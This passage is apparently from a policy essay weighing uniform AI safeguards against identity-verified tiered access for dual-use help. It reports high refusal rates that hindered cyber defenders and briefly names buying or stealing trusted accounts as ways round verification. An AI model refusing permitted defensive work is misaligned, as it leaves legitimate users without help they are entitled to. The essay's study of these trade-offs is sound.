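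A company could avoid all of these problems by giving everyone the same safeguards. Nobody would gain by ageing, buying or stealing a trusted account, and nobody would have to show a passport. But uniform safeguards strict enough to stop attackers also stop defenders. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading AI models.

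Wybitul argues that verification can help honest users but not hurt them if a company asks for it only where it would otherwise refuse. A user who doesn't want to verify gets the same refusal as before, and one who does gets an answer. This is a good argument as far as honest users are concerned, but the public bears the risk that a hostile user will pass the check. For help that could contribute to mass deaths, even a very small chance of a hostile user passing may be too high, and refusing everyone is safer. For ordinary requests, answering everyone is simpler. Tiered access makes most sense between those extremes, where many people need the help for legitimate work and the damage from one wrongly approved user would be serious but limited.
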